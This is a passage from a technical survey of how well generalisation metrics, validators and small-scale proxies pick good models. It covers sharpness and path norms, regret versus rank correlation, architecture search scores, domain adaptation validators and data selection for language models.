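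Zhang and Louis prove a version in which some weight decay remains and the researcher can choose how fast the learning rate grows. They tried it on a fully connected MNIST network, freezing the last layer because no normalisation follows it. As they increased the growth factor, the path norm and PAC-Bayes metrics rose by many orders of magnitude, while the test error stayed near 10%. Nobody would use such a schedule by accident, but under it these metrics can change enormously when the predictions do not change at all. The power-law exponent alpha would not change, because it ignores the scale of the weights.

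### How the jumps affect a rank correlation

The invented example below has three dropout rates and two optimisers. Each cell gives the test error, followed by the path norm.

| Dropout rate | SGD | Adam |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8.0%, 1,100 | 7.9%, 0.1 |
| 0.25 | 9.0%, 2,100 | 9.1%, 0.2 |
| 0 | 10.0%, 3,100 | 9.9%, 0.3 |

For either optimiser alone, the path norm orders the three networks correctly. Between optimisers, it always ranks the Adam network as better, which is correct for five of the nine pairs. The pooled tau is therefore (11 − 4)/15, or 0.47.

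Dividing the three SGD values by 10,000 gives 0.11, 0.21 and 0.31. Only one pair is then in the wrong order, so the pooled tau rises to 0.87. But the granulated coefficient Ψ stays at 0.67, because the Adam network still has the lower path norm at every dropout rate. The noise filter of Dziugaite and colleagues would discard all three comparisons between optimisers, since the errors differ by only 0.1 points. Neither Ψ nor the filter would therefore reveal the 10,000-fold jump.

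The jump can also make a metric look better than it is. If every Adam network had an error 3 points lower, the original path norms would give a pooled tau of 1. Nine of the 15 pairs would then be ranked correctly just because the path norm shows which optimiser was used.

In Zhang and Louis's label-noise experiment, the original PAC-Bayes metric at a learning rate of 0.01 was about 3.6 to 4.7 for networks trained with Adam and about 12 to 13 for those trained with SGD. A pooled ranking would therefore place an Adam network trained on the most corrupted labels ahead of an SGD network trained on correct ones.

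### Does sharpness track generalisation or the learning rate?

Sharpness, which did best in the 2019 study by Jiang and colleagues, depends strongly on the learning rate. One common version is λ_max, the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, which is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. λ_max measures how strongly the loss curves in the direction where it curves most. A gradient step with learning rate η multiplies the distance from the minimum in that direction by 1 − ηλ_max. When λ_max exceeds 2/η, the distance grows with every step, so training cannot settle at that minimum.

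When each step uses the full training set, sharpness typically rises until it reaches about 2/η, where η is the learning rate. That is about 200 at a learning rate of 0.01 and 40 at 0.05. Sharpness usually stays lower with small batches, as *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) explains.

Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2022), in *On the Maximum Hessian Eigenvalue and Generalization*, tested whether lower sharpness goes with better generalisation. They trained a VGG network on CIFAR-10 to 99% training accuracy. With batches of 100 images, a higher learning rate lowered sharpness and improved test accuracy. With batches of 5,000, it still lowered sharpness, but beyond some point accuracy stopped improving. In another experiment with small batches, they raised the learning rate and batch size in proportion, and sharpness fell while accuracy stayed about the same.

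*A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2023) uses adaptive sharpness, which adjusts for the size of each weight and so avoids the rescaling problem. Among 200 ResNets trained on CIFAR-10, adaptive sharpness correlated strongly with test error within groups that had the same data augmentation settings. Across all 200, tau was only 0.30 for one version of the metric and −0.36 for another. Sharpness was consistently lower at higher learning rates, especially within the groups, so the learning rate may explain much of the correlation with test error there.

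Andriushchenko and colleagues also examined 50 copies of the language model BERT that other researchers had fine-tuned, differing only in random seed. Because the hyperparameters were identical, they could not be a common cause of differences in sharpness and test error. The correlation between the two never exceeded 0.04, even on a test where the copies' error ranged from 45% to 95%.

A metric can depend on the learning rate and still add information beyond it. In *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* (2026), raising the learning rate from 0.001 to 0.05 lowered a geometric version of sharpness from 73,102 to 168 and raised MNIST accuracy from 96.8% to 98.5%. At a rate of 0.1, sharpness rose to 3,668 and accuracy fell to 97.7%. The rule "a higher learning rate is better" would not have predicted this decline, but sharpness ranked the three networks correctly.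 However, these results come from a single seed, and the paper also reports a case where a rate of 0.1 gave lower sharpness and worse accuracy.

*Rényi Sharpness* (2025) reports that another version of sharpness has a strong Kendall correlation with the generalisation gap. However, this version has an adjustable parameter, and the paper plots results for the value that gives the highest correlation, which favours the new metric. By contrast, *Generalization at the Edge of Stability* (2026) found a strong negative correlation between ordinary sharpness and the gap in loss when it varied the learning rate, batch size and weight decay of GPT-2 models trained with AdamW.

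The results are mixed partly because training can lower sharpness in different ways. *Does Flatness imply Generalization for Logistic Loss in Univariate Two-Layer ReLU Network?* (2025) shows that a high learning rate η can lead a small network to a sharpness of 2/η either by making its function smoother or by making its predictions more confident, and greater confidence alone does not ensure good generalisation.

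The most direct check is to remove the learning rate's contribution with a partial rank correlation. *On the Limitations of Fractal Dimension as a Measure of Generalization* (2024) did this for metrics based on the fractal dimension of the path the weights follow during training. For most batch sizes, the main metric no longer had a significant correlation with the generalisation gap after controlling for the learning rate. The correlation for a version based on the losses was more robust to this control.

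### Does a useful metric have to be stable?

Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025) argue in *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This* that the optimiser affects what kind of solution a network reaches as well as how fast it gets there. If they are right, a metric should respond to the optimiser. Models with equal test error can still differ in other ways. The BERT models were about equally accurate on ordinary test sentences, but their accuracy on one set of unusual sentences ranged from 5% to 55%.

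Zhang and Louis accept that optimisers matter and object only to metrics that jump while the predictions stay essentially the same. Their instability score matches networks by test error alone, so it can't show whether the predictions changed too. The equivalent schedules rule out such a change because they keep every prediction identical.

A metric can also be useful without being stable everywhere. Nakai and colleagues recommend treating metrics as ranking signals that researchers must test in the conditions where they plan to use them. If all the candidates use Adam, for example, it doesn't matter if the metric jumps between Adam and SGD. But Zhang and Louis found that the path norm's response to label noise could reverse when only the learning rate changed. Researchers would then have to fix the learning rate too, which they often want to tune.

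Better versions of a metric may also solve part of the problem. The PAC-Bayes metric that scales the noise to each weight typically differs by 9% between equally good networks, compared with 68% for the original version. Whether a 9% difference is small enough depends on how much the metric differs between good and bad networks.

Zhang and Louis prefer a PAC-Bayes bound based on the functions that a network can compute. Let P be the probability that a network with random weights fits all n training labels. For a function drawn at random from those that fit the labels, the true error ε satisfies

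−ln(1 − ε) < (ln(1/P) + ln n + ln(1/δ) + ln(1/γ)) / (n − 1),

except with small probabilities set by δ and γ. If random networks rarely fit the labels, P is small and the bound is high. The bound rises as labels become noisier and correctly ranks MNIST as easier than FashionMNIST and FashionMNIST as easier than CIFAR-10. Zhang and Louis estimate P from a theoretical model of infinitely wide networks, which may be inaccurate for networks that people actually use.

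On MNIST, the bound was 10.1% for ResNet-50 and 14.2% for a fully connected network, and ResNet-50 had the lower test error. The ResNet-50 bound was the same for every combination of optimiser and stopping rule, because the bound depends only on the architecture and the training data. Somebody choosing an optimiser or a learning rate would therefore get the same number for every candidate. Zhang and Louis present the bound as a reference for judging other metrics.

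## Does a high rank correlation mean that the metric picks a good model?

A high rank correlation makes a good choice likely but does not guarantee one. Suppose ten models have test errors of 5%, 6% and so on up to 14%. Metric R ranks them correctly except that it puts the worst model first. It gets nine of the 45 pairs wrong, so its tau is 0.6, but it picks the model with 14% error. Metric S puts the best model first and ranks the other nine in reverse. Its tau is −0.6, but it picks the model with 5% error.

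Ranking the worst model first lowers tau less when there are more models. A metric that makes this mistake but otherwise orders n models perfectly has a tau of 1 − 4/n, which is 0.96 for 100 models and 0.998 for the 2,187 networks of Jiang and colleagues. Only a tau above 1 − 4/n rules out picking the worst model.

These cases are extreme. If a metric's mistakes are spread evenly over the ranking, tau is a fair guide to the quality of the choice. For example, if the metric and the test error follow a joint normal distribution, the chosen model is on average a fraction sin(πτ/2) of the way from the average model to the best one. That is 81% for a tau of 0.6 and 31% for a tau of 0.2. How well tau reflects the quality of the choice therefore depends largely on whether real metrics' mistakes are concentrated among the models they rank highest.

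### Scoring the choice itself

Regret is the test error of the chosen model minus the lowest test error among the candidates. It is 9 percentage points for metric R and zero for metric S. Unlike tau, regret reflects the size of a mistake. If the chosen model's test error is 0.1 points above the lowest, regret is 0.1 points, whether that model ranks second or fiftieth.

Normalised regret divides the regret by the difference between the worst and the best candidates' errors, so it runs from 0 to 1. This lets researchers average over collections with different ranges of error, but it makes the score depend on the worst model. Choosing the model with a 9% error from the ten gives a normalised regret of 4/9, or 0.44. If the worst model had failed to train and had an error of 90%, the same choice would score 0.05, although its error would still be 4 points above the best model's.

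The top-k hit rate is the share of collections in which the chosen model is among the best k per cent. Other measures suit someone who can test several candidates before choosing one. *Architecture Augmentation for Performance Predictor Based on Graph Isomorphism* (2022) uses N@K, the true rank among all models of the best model in the metric's top K. *CLOSE* (2022) uses precision at K, the share of the metric's top K models that are among the true best K.

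Top-weighted rank correlations include every model but give more weight to those near the top. Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2022), in *Three New Validators and a Large-Scale Benchmark Ranking for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, give each model the weight

w = max(r_metric/n, r_accuracy/n)²,

where each rank r runs from 1 for the lowest value to n for the highest. A model therefore counts heavily if the metric ranks it highly or if it really is accurate. They then compute a version of Spearman's coefficient with these weights. The table compares the measures for the ten models.

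| Measure | Metric R | Metric S |
|---|---|---|
| Kendall's tau | 0.60 | −0.60 |
| Spearman's coefficient | 0.45 | −0.45 |
| Weighted Spearman coefficient | 0.11 | −0.07 |
| Regret | 9 points | 0 points |
| Normalised regret | 1 | 0 |
| N@2 | 1 | 1 |
| Precision at 2 | 50% | 50% |

The weights bring the two coefficients much closer together, but metric R still scores higher than metric S. N@2 is the same for both because the best model is among the top two in either ranking, so a team that can test two models would find it with either metric.

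Musgrave and colleagues also considered the average accuracy of the N training runs that a metric ranks highest. They preferred the weighted correlation as a general measure because it uses all the models and N is an arbitrary choice. Adding random noise to the accuracies also hardly changed the order of the metrics by weighted correlation, but it changed their order by top-N accuracy considerably, even with N = 100. Regret depends on a single model per collection, so researchers need many collections to estimate it well.

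The mismatch also affects metrics for uncertainty estimates. Schneider and colleagues prove that none of seven common metrics for classifiers consistently ranks models by how well they select the k most promising items from a list. The value of such a selection depends only on the selected items, but the metrics score every prediction.

### Choosing networks for corrupted photographs

Nakai and colleagues tested how well metrics rank networks and how well they pick a good one, using the same networks for both. They trained about 13,000 networks on CIFAR-10. The architectures were a simple three-layer network, a 32-layer ResNet and Network-in-Network. They varied the optimiser, learning rate, batch size, dropout and weight decay, and also depth and width for Network-in-Network. They held out 20% of the training images for validation and computed 40 metrics without using any test images.

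They then tested the networks on ordinary CIFAR-10 images and two altered versions. CIFAR-10-C adds corruptions such as noise and blur, and CIFAR-10-P contains short sequences of gradually changing images. The main target was the gap between accuracy on the training images and accuracy on the altered ones.

The first stage used the granulated coefficient Ψ, and the results on clean images did not carry over to corrupted ones. Among the Network-in-Network models, calibration metrics had an average Ψ of −0.02 for the gap on clean images and 0.36 for the gap on corrupted images. For gradient-based metrics, the average rose from −0.09 to 0.24. Someone who screened metrics on clean images would have rejected both families. However, for the other two architectures, calibration metrics had an average Ψ below 0.1 on corrupted images.

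Ψ also depends on which quantity the metric is used to predict. Among the ResNets, the basic sharpness metric had a Ψ of 0.24 for the clean gap, 0.19 for the gap on corrupted images, and −0.06 for the drop in accuracy between clean and corrupted test images.

The second stage measured sign-error, the rate of misordered pairs, for each hyperparameter. For Network-in-Network, many metrics were less reliable along the learning rate than along weight decay, but this may not hold for every architecture. Among the ResNets, the sharpness metric that did best in the third stage had an average tau of 0.44 along the learning rate and 0.11 along weight decay.

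In the third stage, Nakai and colleagues used each metric to choose one network from each of 26 candidate sets. The networks in a set had the same architecture and came from the same hyperparameter search. The main analysis included only networks with a training loss of at most 0.01.

| Basis for the choice | Normalised regret | 95% interval | Choice in the best 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best sharpness metric | 0.132 | 0.084 to 0.188 | 58% |
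| Sensitivity of the loss to the input image | 0.135 | 0.088 to 0.189 | 65% |
| Clean validation accuracy | 0.178 | 0.111 to 0.255 | 58% |
| Training loss | 0.195 | 0.122 to 0.275 | 50% |
| Random choice | 0.394 | 0.360 to 0.426 | 20% |
| Clean validation loss | 0.435 | 0.302 to 0.573 | 23% |

The best sharpness metric takes the largest rise in training loss under random changes to the weights and multiplies it by how far the weights have moved from their initial values. The networks it picked had gaps that were on average 13% of the way from the smallest to the largest. Validation accuracy did nearly as well, and each metric picked a network in the best 20% in 15 of the 26 sets. The study gives no interval for the difference between the two, so it does not establish that sharpness is better.

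Validation loss did much worse than validation accuracy, probably because the loss heavily penalises confident mistakes, so it can be lower for a less confident network that mislabels more images.

Some metrics did worse than choosing a model at random. The Frobenius distance from the initial weights had a normalised regret of 0.753. Parameter count had a normalised regret of 0.351, but it distinguishes only the Network-in-Network models, so the choice among the others was arbitrary.

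The calibration metrics had a high Ψ but were no better than simpler quantities for selecting a model. Expected calibration error, the average difference between a network's confidence and its accuracy, had a normalised regret of 0.206, which is 0.011 worse than the training loss (interval 0.003 to 0.023).

### How far the result can be trusted

As Nakai and colleagues acknowledge, the target was a small gap, which need not mean high accuracy. This puts validation accuracy at a disadvantage.

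The training-loss threshold, which excluded about a quarter of the networks, limits this problem, but the researchers did not set it in advance. When they removed it, normalised regret fell from 0.132 to 0.071 for the best sharpness metric and from 0.435 to 0.153 for the path norm, but rose from 0.178 to 0.300 for validation accuracy. Networks that have hardly learned anything probably explain much of this change. They tend to have small weights and small generalisation gaps, so a metric can score well if it leads to their selection, while selecting by validation accuracy correctly avoids them.

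The intervals are wide, and they are probably still too narrow because the bootstrap treats the 26 candidate sets as independent. The sets come from only 13 groups of networks, each tested on both CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-10-P. The best sharpness metric is also the best of 40, so some of its lead may be luck. Evaluating the metrics on a new set of networks would test this.

### Scores for untrained networks

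Neural architecture search has the same problem at an earlier stage. The aim is to find a good architecture among thousands or more without training them all. Researchers therefore use training-free scores, which take only one or a few passes through an untrained network. The obvious baseline for these scores is the parameter count.

*Evaluating Efficient Performance Estimators of Neural Architectures* (2020) tested such scores on NAS-Bench-201, a public collection of architectures with known accuracies. Two scores that measure how differently an untrained network responds to different images had taus of 0.611 and 0.608, about the same as the parameter count at 0.606. But only 15.8% and 8.7% of the architectures they ranked in the top 5% were actually in the top 5%, compared with 5% for random choice. Under the normal distribution described earlier, a tau of 0.61 would give about 50%, so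 these scores are far worse at identifying the top architectures than expected from their correlations.

A survey, *Zero-Shot Neural Architecture Search* (2023), found the same weakness more generally. Over all architectures, the scores did not necessarily correlate better with accuracy than the parameter count did. Among highly accurate architectures, both correlated much less well. Some decline is inevitable because good architectures have similar accuracies and are harder to rank, but these are the architectures that a search has to distinguish between.

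Scores with different formulas can also lead to the same choice. In *Zero-Shot NAS via the Suppression of Local Entropy Decrease* (2024), selecting by any of three leading scores gave the same architectures as selecting by parameter count, in a collection where the connections between layers vary. The paper's own score was less closely related to the parameter count, and selecting by it gave more accurate architectures. *ZAPS* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.996 between the parameter count and the number of arithmetic operations on NAS-Bench-201. Combining several scores may therefore add little information.

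According to *CoRA-NAS* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), no single training-free score reliably beats parameter count both when size varies and when the connections vary. Their method averages the rankings from five scores, then trains about 6% of the architectures for a few epochs and uses their early validation results to correct the ranking. This gave Spearman coefficients between 0.715 and 0.946 on four collections.

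On CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, the best architecture they found had an accuracy of 73.32%, compared with 73.37% for the best in the collection. The regret is 0.05 points. In the collection where only size varies, the combined scores did not beat the parameter count until the researchers added the early training results. Even this success relies partly on validation data.

### Choosing a model without labels

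In unsupervised domain adaptation, a model learns from labelled source data, such as photographs, and unlabelled target data, such as sketches. An ordinary validation set for the target would need labels, so researchers use substitute scores called validators. The simplest validator is accuracy on held-out source data.

Musgrave and colleagues compared validators on a million checkpoints from ten adaptation algorithms. One validator, which measures how clearly the model's features form clusters, had a Spearman coefficient of 0.585 on a transfer from artworks to photographs. Its weighted coefficient was 0.0, because the least accurate checkpoints had the highest scores. Another validator measures the model's confidence. Its coefficient fell from 0.845 to 0.247 on the reverse transfer, where checkpoints with accuracies from 40% to 70% had almost the same score.

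They also found real cases that resemble metric R. On DomainNet126, a collection of photographs, paintings, sketches and clip art, source accuracy ordered most checkpoints correctly but put the unadapted model first. The weighted coefficient was still 0.53 and 0.38 in two of these cases. For one algorithm adapting from clip art to paintings, choosing by source accuracy gave an accuracy of 36.4%, the same as no adaptation, while choosing with target labels gave 44.6%.

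*How Far from Clinical Deployment?* (Xiong, Gallée and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 validators on more than 80,000 medical imaging models. In one transfer between two sets of brain scans, source error had a Spearman coefficient of 0.57 among the checkpoints of a single algorithm, but −0.04 across algorithms. Pooling the algorithms may not explain the whole decline. The second figure includes only the ten checkpoints per algorithm that the validator ranked highest, and a narrower range of scores usually lowers a correlation.

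In the same transfer, a validator with a coefficient of 0.24 led to a model with 81.0% accuracy, while one with a coefficient of 0.16 led to a model with 83.2%. This illustrates that a validator with a higher coefficient can lead to a less accurate model, but the difference in accuracy is small compared with the variation between repetitions of the experiment.

Across eleven transfers, the model chosen by the best validator was on average 6.4 points less accurate than the best available model. In practice the loss would be larger, because the researchers needed target labels to know which validator was best for each transfer. But part of the 6.4 points is probably luck. Each test set contained only about 100 brain scans, so a measured accuracy of 90% has a standard error of 3 points. The highest of more than a thousand such measurements is likely to overstate that model's true accuracy. Any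 study that measures regret against the best observed result has this problem.

One remedy is to use validators only to compare checkpoints of the same algorithm, which they do better than comparing across algorithms. Xiong, Gallée and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Practical Algorithm Selection for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation in Medical Imaging*, use each validator to select one checkpoint within each algorithm. They average the predictions of the selected checkpoints and choose the model that agrees most with that average. Over seven transfers, this reduced the average loss from 9.3 points for the best single validator to 6.4. When the validators were used to select checkpoints from all algorithms pooled together, the loss was 9.1 points. They suggest that validators may then give higher scores to algorithms whose training objective resembles the validator's own formula.

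### The validation set as the baseline to beat

Accuracy on held-out source data is a strong baseline for choosing a model, even when the target data differ. It was the best validator for six of the ten algorithms that Musgrave and colleagues tested. In three transfers from photographs to other kinds of image, *Consensus-Driven Active Model Selection* (2025) reports regrets of 0.5, 4.5 and 1.3 points for source accuracy. Deep embedded validation, which gives more weight to source examples that resemble the target, had regrets of 4.6, 49.3 and 34.7 points. Its scores have no upper limit, so a few extreme values can lead to a poor choice of model.

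Using source data in more elaborate ways does not reliably help. In *When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer*, Zaveri (2026) chose hyperparameters by testing on whole source domains left out of training, which seems closer to real use than testing on a mixture of all the source domains. This gave no consistent advantage on new domains, although the study does not show that the two approaches are equally good.

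Choosing a model with a few target labels can work better than using any validator. In their larger study, Xiong and colleagues labelled a small part of the target data and chose the checkpoint with the highest accuracy on it. With 25 labelled brain scans, or 5% of the images in the other transfers, the average accuracy was 79.5%. The best validator for each transfer, chosen with hindsight, gave 78.2%, and the best available models averaged 84.5%. The comparison slightly favours the labelled sample, because its images were also part of the final test. With five scans or 1% of the images, the average was only 74.8%. Labelling can also take a lot of work, since 1% of one set of chest X-rays is more than 260 images and even a single brain scan takes an expert a long time.

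## Do the same problems arise when small runs or training loss guide choices about large language models?

The same problems arise, and mistakes matter more, because a developer may be able to afford only one full-size training run and has to choose the training text and hyperparameters before it starts. Developers often train a small model on each candidate dataset, then use the dataset that produced the best small model for the full-size run. They also compare models by pretraining loss, which is lower when a model predicts the next word of ordinary text better. They expect the model with the lowest loss to be the best after fine-tuning, which is further training on a particular task.

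### How often small models pick the better dataset

Decision accuracy is the share of pairs of datasets that rank in the same order with small models as with large ones. In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) measured it with 1,050 models. They trained models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, on each of 25 datasets with three random seeds, though at the smaller sizes they stopped the second and third runs early. They took the correct order to be the ranking of datasets by the 1-billion-parameter models' average accuracy on ten multiple-choice benchmarks.

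Models with 150 million parameters ordered about 80% of the 300 pairs correctly, a tau of 0.6. Training each one took about 2% of the computation needed for a 1-billion-parameter model, because it was smaller and was trained on less text. Some benchmarks were much easier to predict than others. Very small models gave a reliable ranking on ARC Easy, a set of school science questions. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the only rankings better than chance came from partly trained models of the full target size.

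Ranking datasets at one model size cannot predict a crossover, where a dataset that is worse for small models becomes better for large ones. Fitting a curve to results from several sizes and extrapolating it could in principle predict one. Magnusson and colleagues tried eight versions of this method, and none led to better decisions than ranking at one size for the same amount of computation.

The 80% figure combines pairs of unrelated text collections with pairs of differently filtered versions of the same collection. If we group the datasets by source, only about one pair in seven is of the second kind. Small models could therefore order those pairs no better than chance and still reach 80% overall if they ordered 85% of the other pairs correctly. Someone tuning a filter needs to know the decision accuracy for pairs within a group.

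A method can have high decision accuracy, or a high tau, and still make a bad choice. With 25 datasets, it can rank the worst one first and have a decision accuracy of 92%. *Ninety-Six Percent Correct* (Viola, 2026) calculates the largest possible regret for a given level of agreement. Across all datasets and benchmarks, the scores of DataDecide's 530-million-parameter models have a Pearson correlation of 0.977 with those of the largest models. A method with that correlation could still pick the worst dataset for every benchmark.

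This is possible because a pooled correlation also rises when a method shows which benchmarks are hard, which does not help anyone choose a dataset. It is a worst case, and choices based on the 530-million-parameter models were not actually that bad. Viola also checked which statistic best ranked the 13 smaller model sizes by their actual regret. The average of the within-benchmark correlations did slightly better than the pooled correlation, with a tau of 0.87 against 0.79. With 13 sizes, that difference amounts to only about three pairs out of 78.

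### Signal and noise

A benchmark is useful for comparing datasets only if the differences between models are larger than the random variation in their scores. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, define the two quantities as

signal = (highest score − lowest score) / mean score,

noise = standard deviation of a model's score over its last few checkpoints / mean of those scores.

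They take the signal from a group of models trained with similar amounts of computation. Measuring noise between checkpoints needs no extra training runs, and this noise correlated strongly with the variation between runs with different random seeds or different orders of the training text.

Suppose the scores of 25 small models range from 30% to 40%, and a typical model's score varies between checkpoints with a standard deviation of 0.7 points. Dividing the 10-point range by 0.7 gives a signal-to-noise ratio of about 14.

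Heineman and colleagues used the DataDecide models with 60 million to 750 million parameters to predict how the largest DataDecide models would rank. Across benchmarks, the signal-to-noise ratio had a correlation of 0.79 with decision accuracy and accounted for 63% of its variance. Neither signal nor noise alone predicted decision accuracy well.

Like a pooled tau, the ratio depends on which candidates the researcher includes. Adding a very poor dataset that scores 20% would double the ratio in the example without making the other 25 any easier to compare. It would also raise decision accuracy by adding 25 easy pairs.

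The researchers then tried three ways of improving the ratio. One was to keep only a benchmark's highest-ratio subtasks. Using 16 subtasks of MMLU raised decision accuracy by 2.6 percentage points over the full test, and using six subtasks of AutoBencher, a benchmark written by a language model, raised it by 5 points. The researchers suggest that a low ratio may indicate poor questions, since ten of the 20 MMLU subtasks with the most labelling errors were also among the 20 with the lowest ratios. But MMLU has 57 subtasks, so about seven would overlap by chance.

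Another method was to average each model's score over its last few checkpoints. This raised decision accuracy from 68.9% to 71.3% for the average of all 30 benchmarks. Decision accuracy changed by less than one percentage point for most individual benchmarks, and fell slightly for some.

The largest gains came from replacing accuracy with bits per byte, which measures how improbable the model finds the correct answer, divided by the answer's length. The table shows results for models with 150 million parameters predicting the ranking at 1 billion. The ratios are for the larger models.

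| Benchmark | Ratio, usual score | Ratio, bits per byte | Decision accuracy, usual score | Decision accuracy, bits per byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minerva MATH (mathematics) | 1.9 | 88.6 | 51.0% | 90.0% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 6.1 | 25.1 | 74.3% | 95.7% |
| HellaSwag (completing a passage) | 11.8 | 14.9 | 74.3% | 95.3% |
| PIQA (everyday physics) | 4.2 | 8.8 | 73.3% | 72.7% |
| Average of all 30 | 10.0 | 31.5 | 77.0% | 83.7% |

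The ratio is only a rough guide to these gains. It rose by about a quarter for HellaSwag, where decision accuracy improved by 21 points, and doubled for PIQA, where decision accuracy did not improve.

Part of the gain may also come from changing the target. The paper's formula for decision accuracy uses the same score for small and large models, so with bits per byte the small models are no longer used to predict how many problems the large ones solve. Magnusson and colleagues kept the large models' accuracy as the target and changed only the small models' score, to the probability of the correct answer. Decision accuracy then rose from near chance to about 80% on two programming benchmarks but stayed near chance on two mathematics benchmarks. On the mathematics benchmarks, it exceeded 80% only when they also used probabilities for the large models. The jump from 51% to 90% on Minerva MATH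 therefore may not help a developer who wants the model that solves the most problems.

Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, still aimed to predict accuracy, but obtained better rankings from much smaller models. They ran each small model on worked solutions written by a stronger model, and recorded how often the next token (a word or part of a word) was among the small model's five most likely predictions. When they gave common tokens more weight, this score ordered more than 85% of the DataDecide pairs correctly with about 0.001% of the target model's computation. Testing small models directly would take more than 10% to match that. But they chose the score from 80 candidates after seeing the results on these 25 datasets, so it may do less well on new ones.

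### When each dataset gets its own learning rate

In DataDecide, the learning rate and batch size depend on the size of the model but not on the dataset. A developer, though, would normally tune the hyperparameters for the chosen dataset. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, argue that datasets should be compared by the models they produce after such tuning.

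They show that a small change in the learning rate can reverse which of two training datasets looks better. They trained GPT-2 models with 125 million parameters on DCLM, a widely used collection of web text, and on a version of it with stricter removal of repeated text. The original dataset gave a lower validation loss and better benchmark results at the lower of two similar learning rates, but the stricter version was better on both measures at the higher rate.

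Wang and colleagues explain the reversal by approximating the change in validation loss after one training step with learning rate η:

change ≈ −η (g_val · g) + (η²/2) gᵀHg.

Here g is the gradient on the training data, g_val is the gradient on the validation data, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the validation loss. The first term depends on how closely the two gradients align, and the second on how sharply the validation loss curves along the step. Because the second term grows with the square of η, it hardly matters at low learning rates but can determine the outcome of the comparison at higher ones.

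Suppose the change is −3η + 10η² for dataset A and −2η + 2η² for dataset B.

| Learning rate | Change in loss, A | Change in loss, B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −0.029 | −0.020 |
| 0.2 | −0.200 | −0.320 |
| Best rate for each dataset | −0.225 | −0.500 |

A is better at 0.01, but B is better at 0.2 and also when each dataset has its best learning rate.

Wang and colleagues propose training the small models with a very low learning rate, about 0.00001 to 0.000001, ten to a hundred times lower than usual. The one-step formula alone does not justify this, since the lowest learning rate in the example leads to the wrong choice of dataset. They support the proposal with experiments and a proof for random-feature models, a simplified kind of network. The proof shows that if such a model is wide enough and the learning rate low enough, it very probably ranks two datasets in the same order as an infinitely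 wide model.

Wang and colleagues built 23 datasets and tuned the large models separately for each one. With standard learning rates, the small models' ranking of the datasets had a Spearman coefficient below 0.75 with that of the tuned large models. With sufficiently low rates, it was above 0.92 for all three families of small model they tried. Low rates also led to better choices of dataset. With a standard rate, a team that trained large models on only the small models' top few datasets could end up with a validation loss more than 0.25 higher than the best dataset would have given. The largest target models had about 1 billion parameters, and every model read its text only once, so the use of low rates is untested for larger models or repeated text.

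These reversals differ from Simpson's paradox. Each comparison is within a slice, because the small models being compared have the same size and learning rate and differ only in their data. The rankings in two slices contradict each other, and neither has to match the ranking after tuning. The choice of depth in the grid of twelve networks is similar, since a careful practitioner would tune each depth before comparing depths.

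The best choice of data can also depend on model size. *Open-sci-ref-0.02* (2025) compares datasets at four model sizes from 0.13 to 1.7 billion parameters and finds most rankings stable, but one dataset, Mixture Vitae, rose from near the bottom at the smallest size to the middle group at the largest. *InfoLaw* (2026), which predicts loss from the mixture of training data, describes a more systematic shift, in which small models and short runs benefit more from a high share of high-quality text, while large models and long runs benefit more from variety. A developer who relied on small runs could therefore filter the data too strictly.

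### Does a lower pretraining loss mean a better model after fine-tuning?

A lower loss usually means a better fine-tuned model when the loss falls because the model is larger. It is a much less reliable guide among models of the same size. In an early study with simplified datasets, *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022) trained for longer, used larger models or changed the training algorithm, and produced models with the same minimal loss but different performance on later tasks. Among these models, those in flatter regions of the loss did better.

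Zeng, Hui and colleagues (2025), in *Can Pre-training Indicators Reliably Predict Fine-tuning Outcomes of LLMs?*, found that lower loss before fine-tuning can even go with worse performance afterwards. They made 50 variants of a model with 1 billion parameters by changing the training objective, the mixture of text and how they filtered or labelled it. They then fine-tuned every variant and compared all 1,225 pairs. The table shows how often several measurements taken before fine-tuning correctly predicted the better model in a pair. Perplexity is a transformation of the loss and ranks models in the same order as the loss does.

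| Measurement before fine-tuning | Common-sense questions | Questions with retrieved documents | Questions from memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on the next word | 33% | 38% | 35% |
| Perplexity on missing passages | 70% | 62% | 61% |
| Score on questions with documents, given five examples | 70% | 77% | 70% |

Ordinary perplexity was worse than guessing on all three kinds of task, with taus between −0.34 and −0.24. Perplexity's accuracy fell further as the difference between the fine-tuned models grew, so noise does not explain this result. For the pairs with the largest differences, the score with five examples was right about 90% of the time.

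Training loss can predict results across model sizes even if it fails to do so among models of any one size, because larger models tend to have both a lower loss and better results. However, Zeng and colleagues tested only one size and rely on earlier studies for the trend across sizes.

The 50 variants also do not form a slice, because some learned to predict the next word and others to fill in missing passages. Training on missing passages probably makes a model worse at predicting the next word, though it can help with fine-tuning. The training objective may therefore be a common cause behind much of the reversal, and loss might be a better guide among variants that differ only in their data.

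*Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (Han, Bordt and colleagues, 2026) provides a cleaner test, because only the weight decay during pretraining varies within each group of models. In one group, models with 1 billion parameters were trained on 140 tokens per parameter. With weight decay of 0.1, 0.3 and 1.0, their validation losses were 2.609, 2.621 and 2.706. After fine-tuning on six reasoning tasks, the model with 0.3 was the best on average and the one with 0.1 was the worst. Ranking the models by validation loss therefore put only one of the three pairs in the right order, and choosing the model with the lowest loss would have selected the worst one.

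The reversal had exceptions in all five groups, where some models with a lower loss also did better after fine-tuning. For the largest models, with 4 billion parameters, a weight decay of 1.0 gave both the lowest loss and the best results after fine-tuning. Each group contains at most ten models, so Han and colleagues treat the correlations within them as only suggestive. In further experiments on one group, they varied the pretraining learning rate and several fine-tuning hyperparameters. Models with higher weight decay still did better after fine-tuning, so the benefit does not depend on a single configuration.

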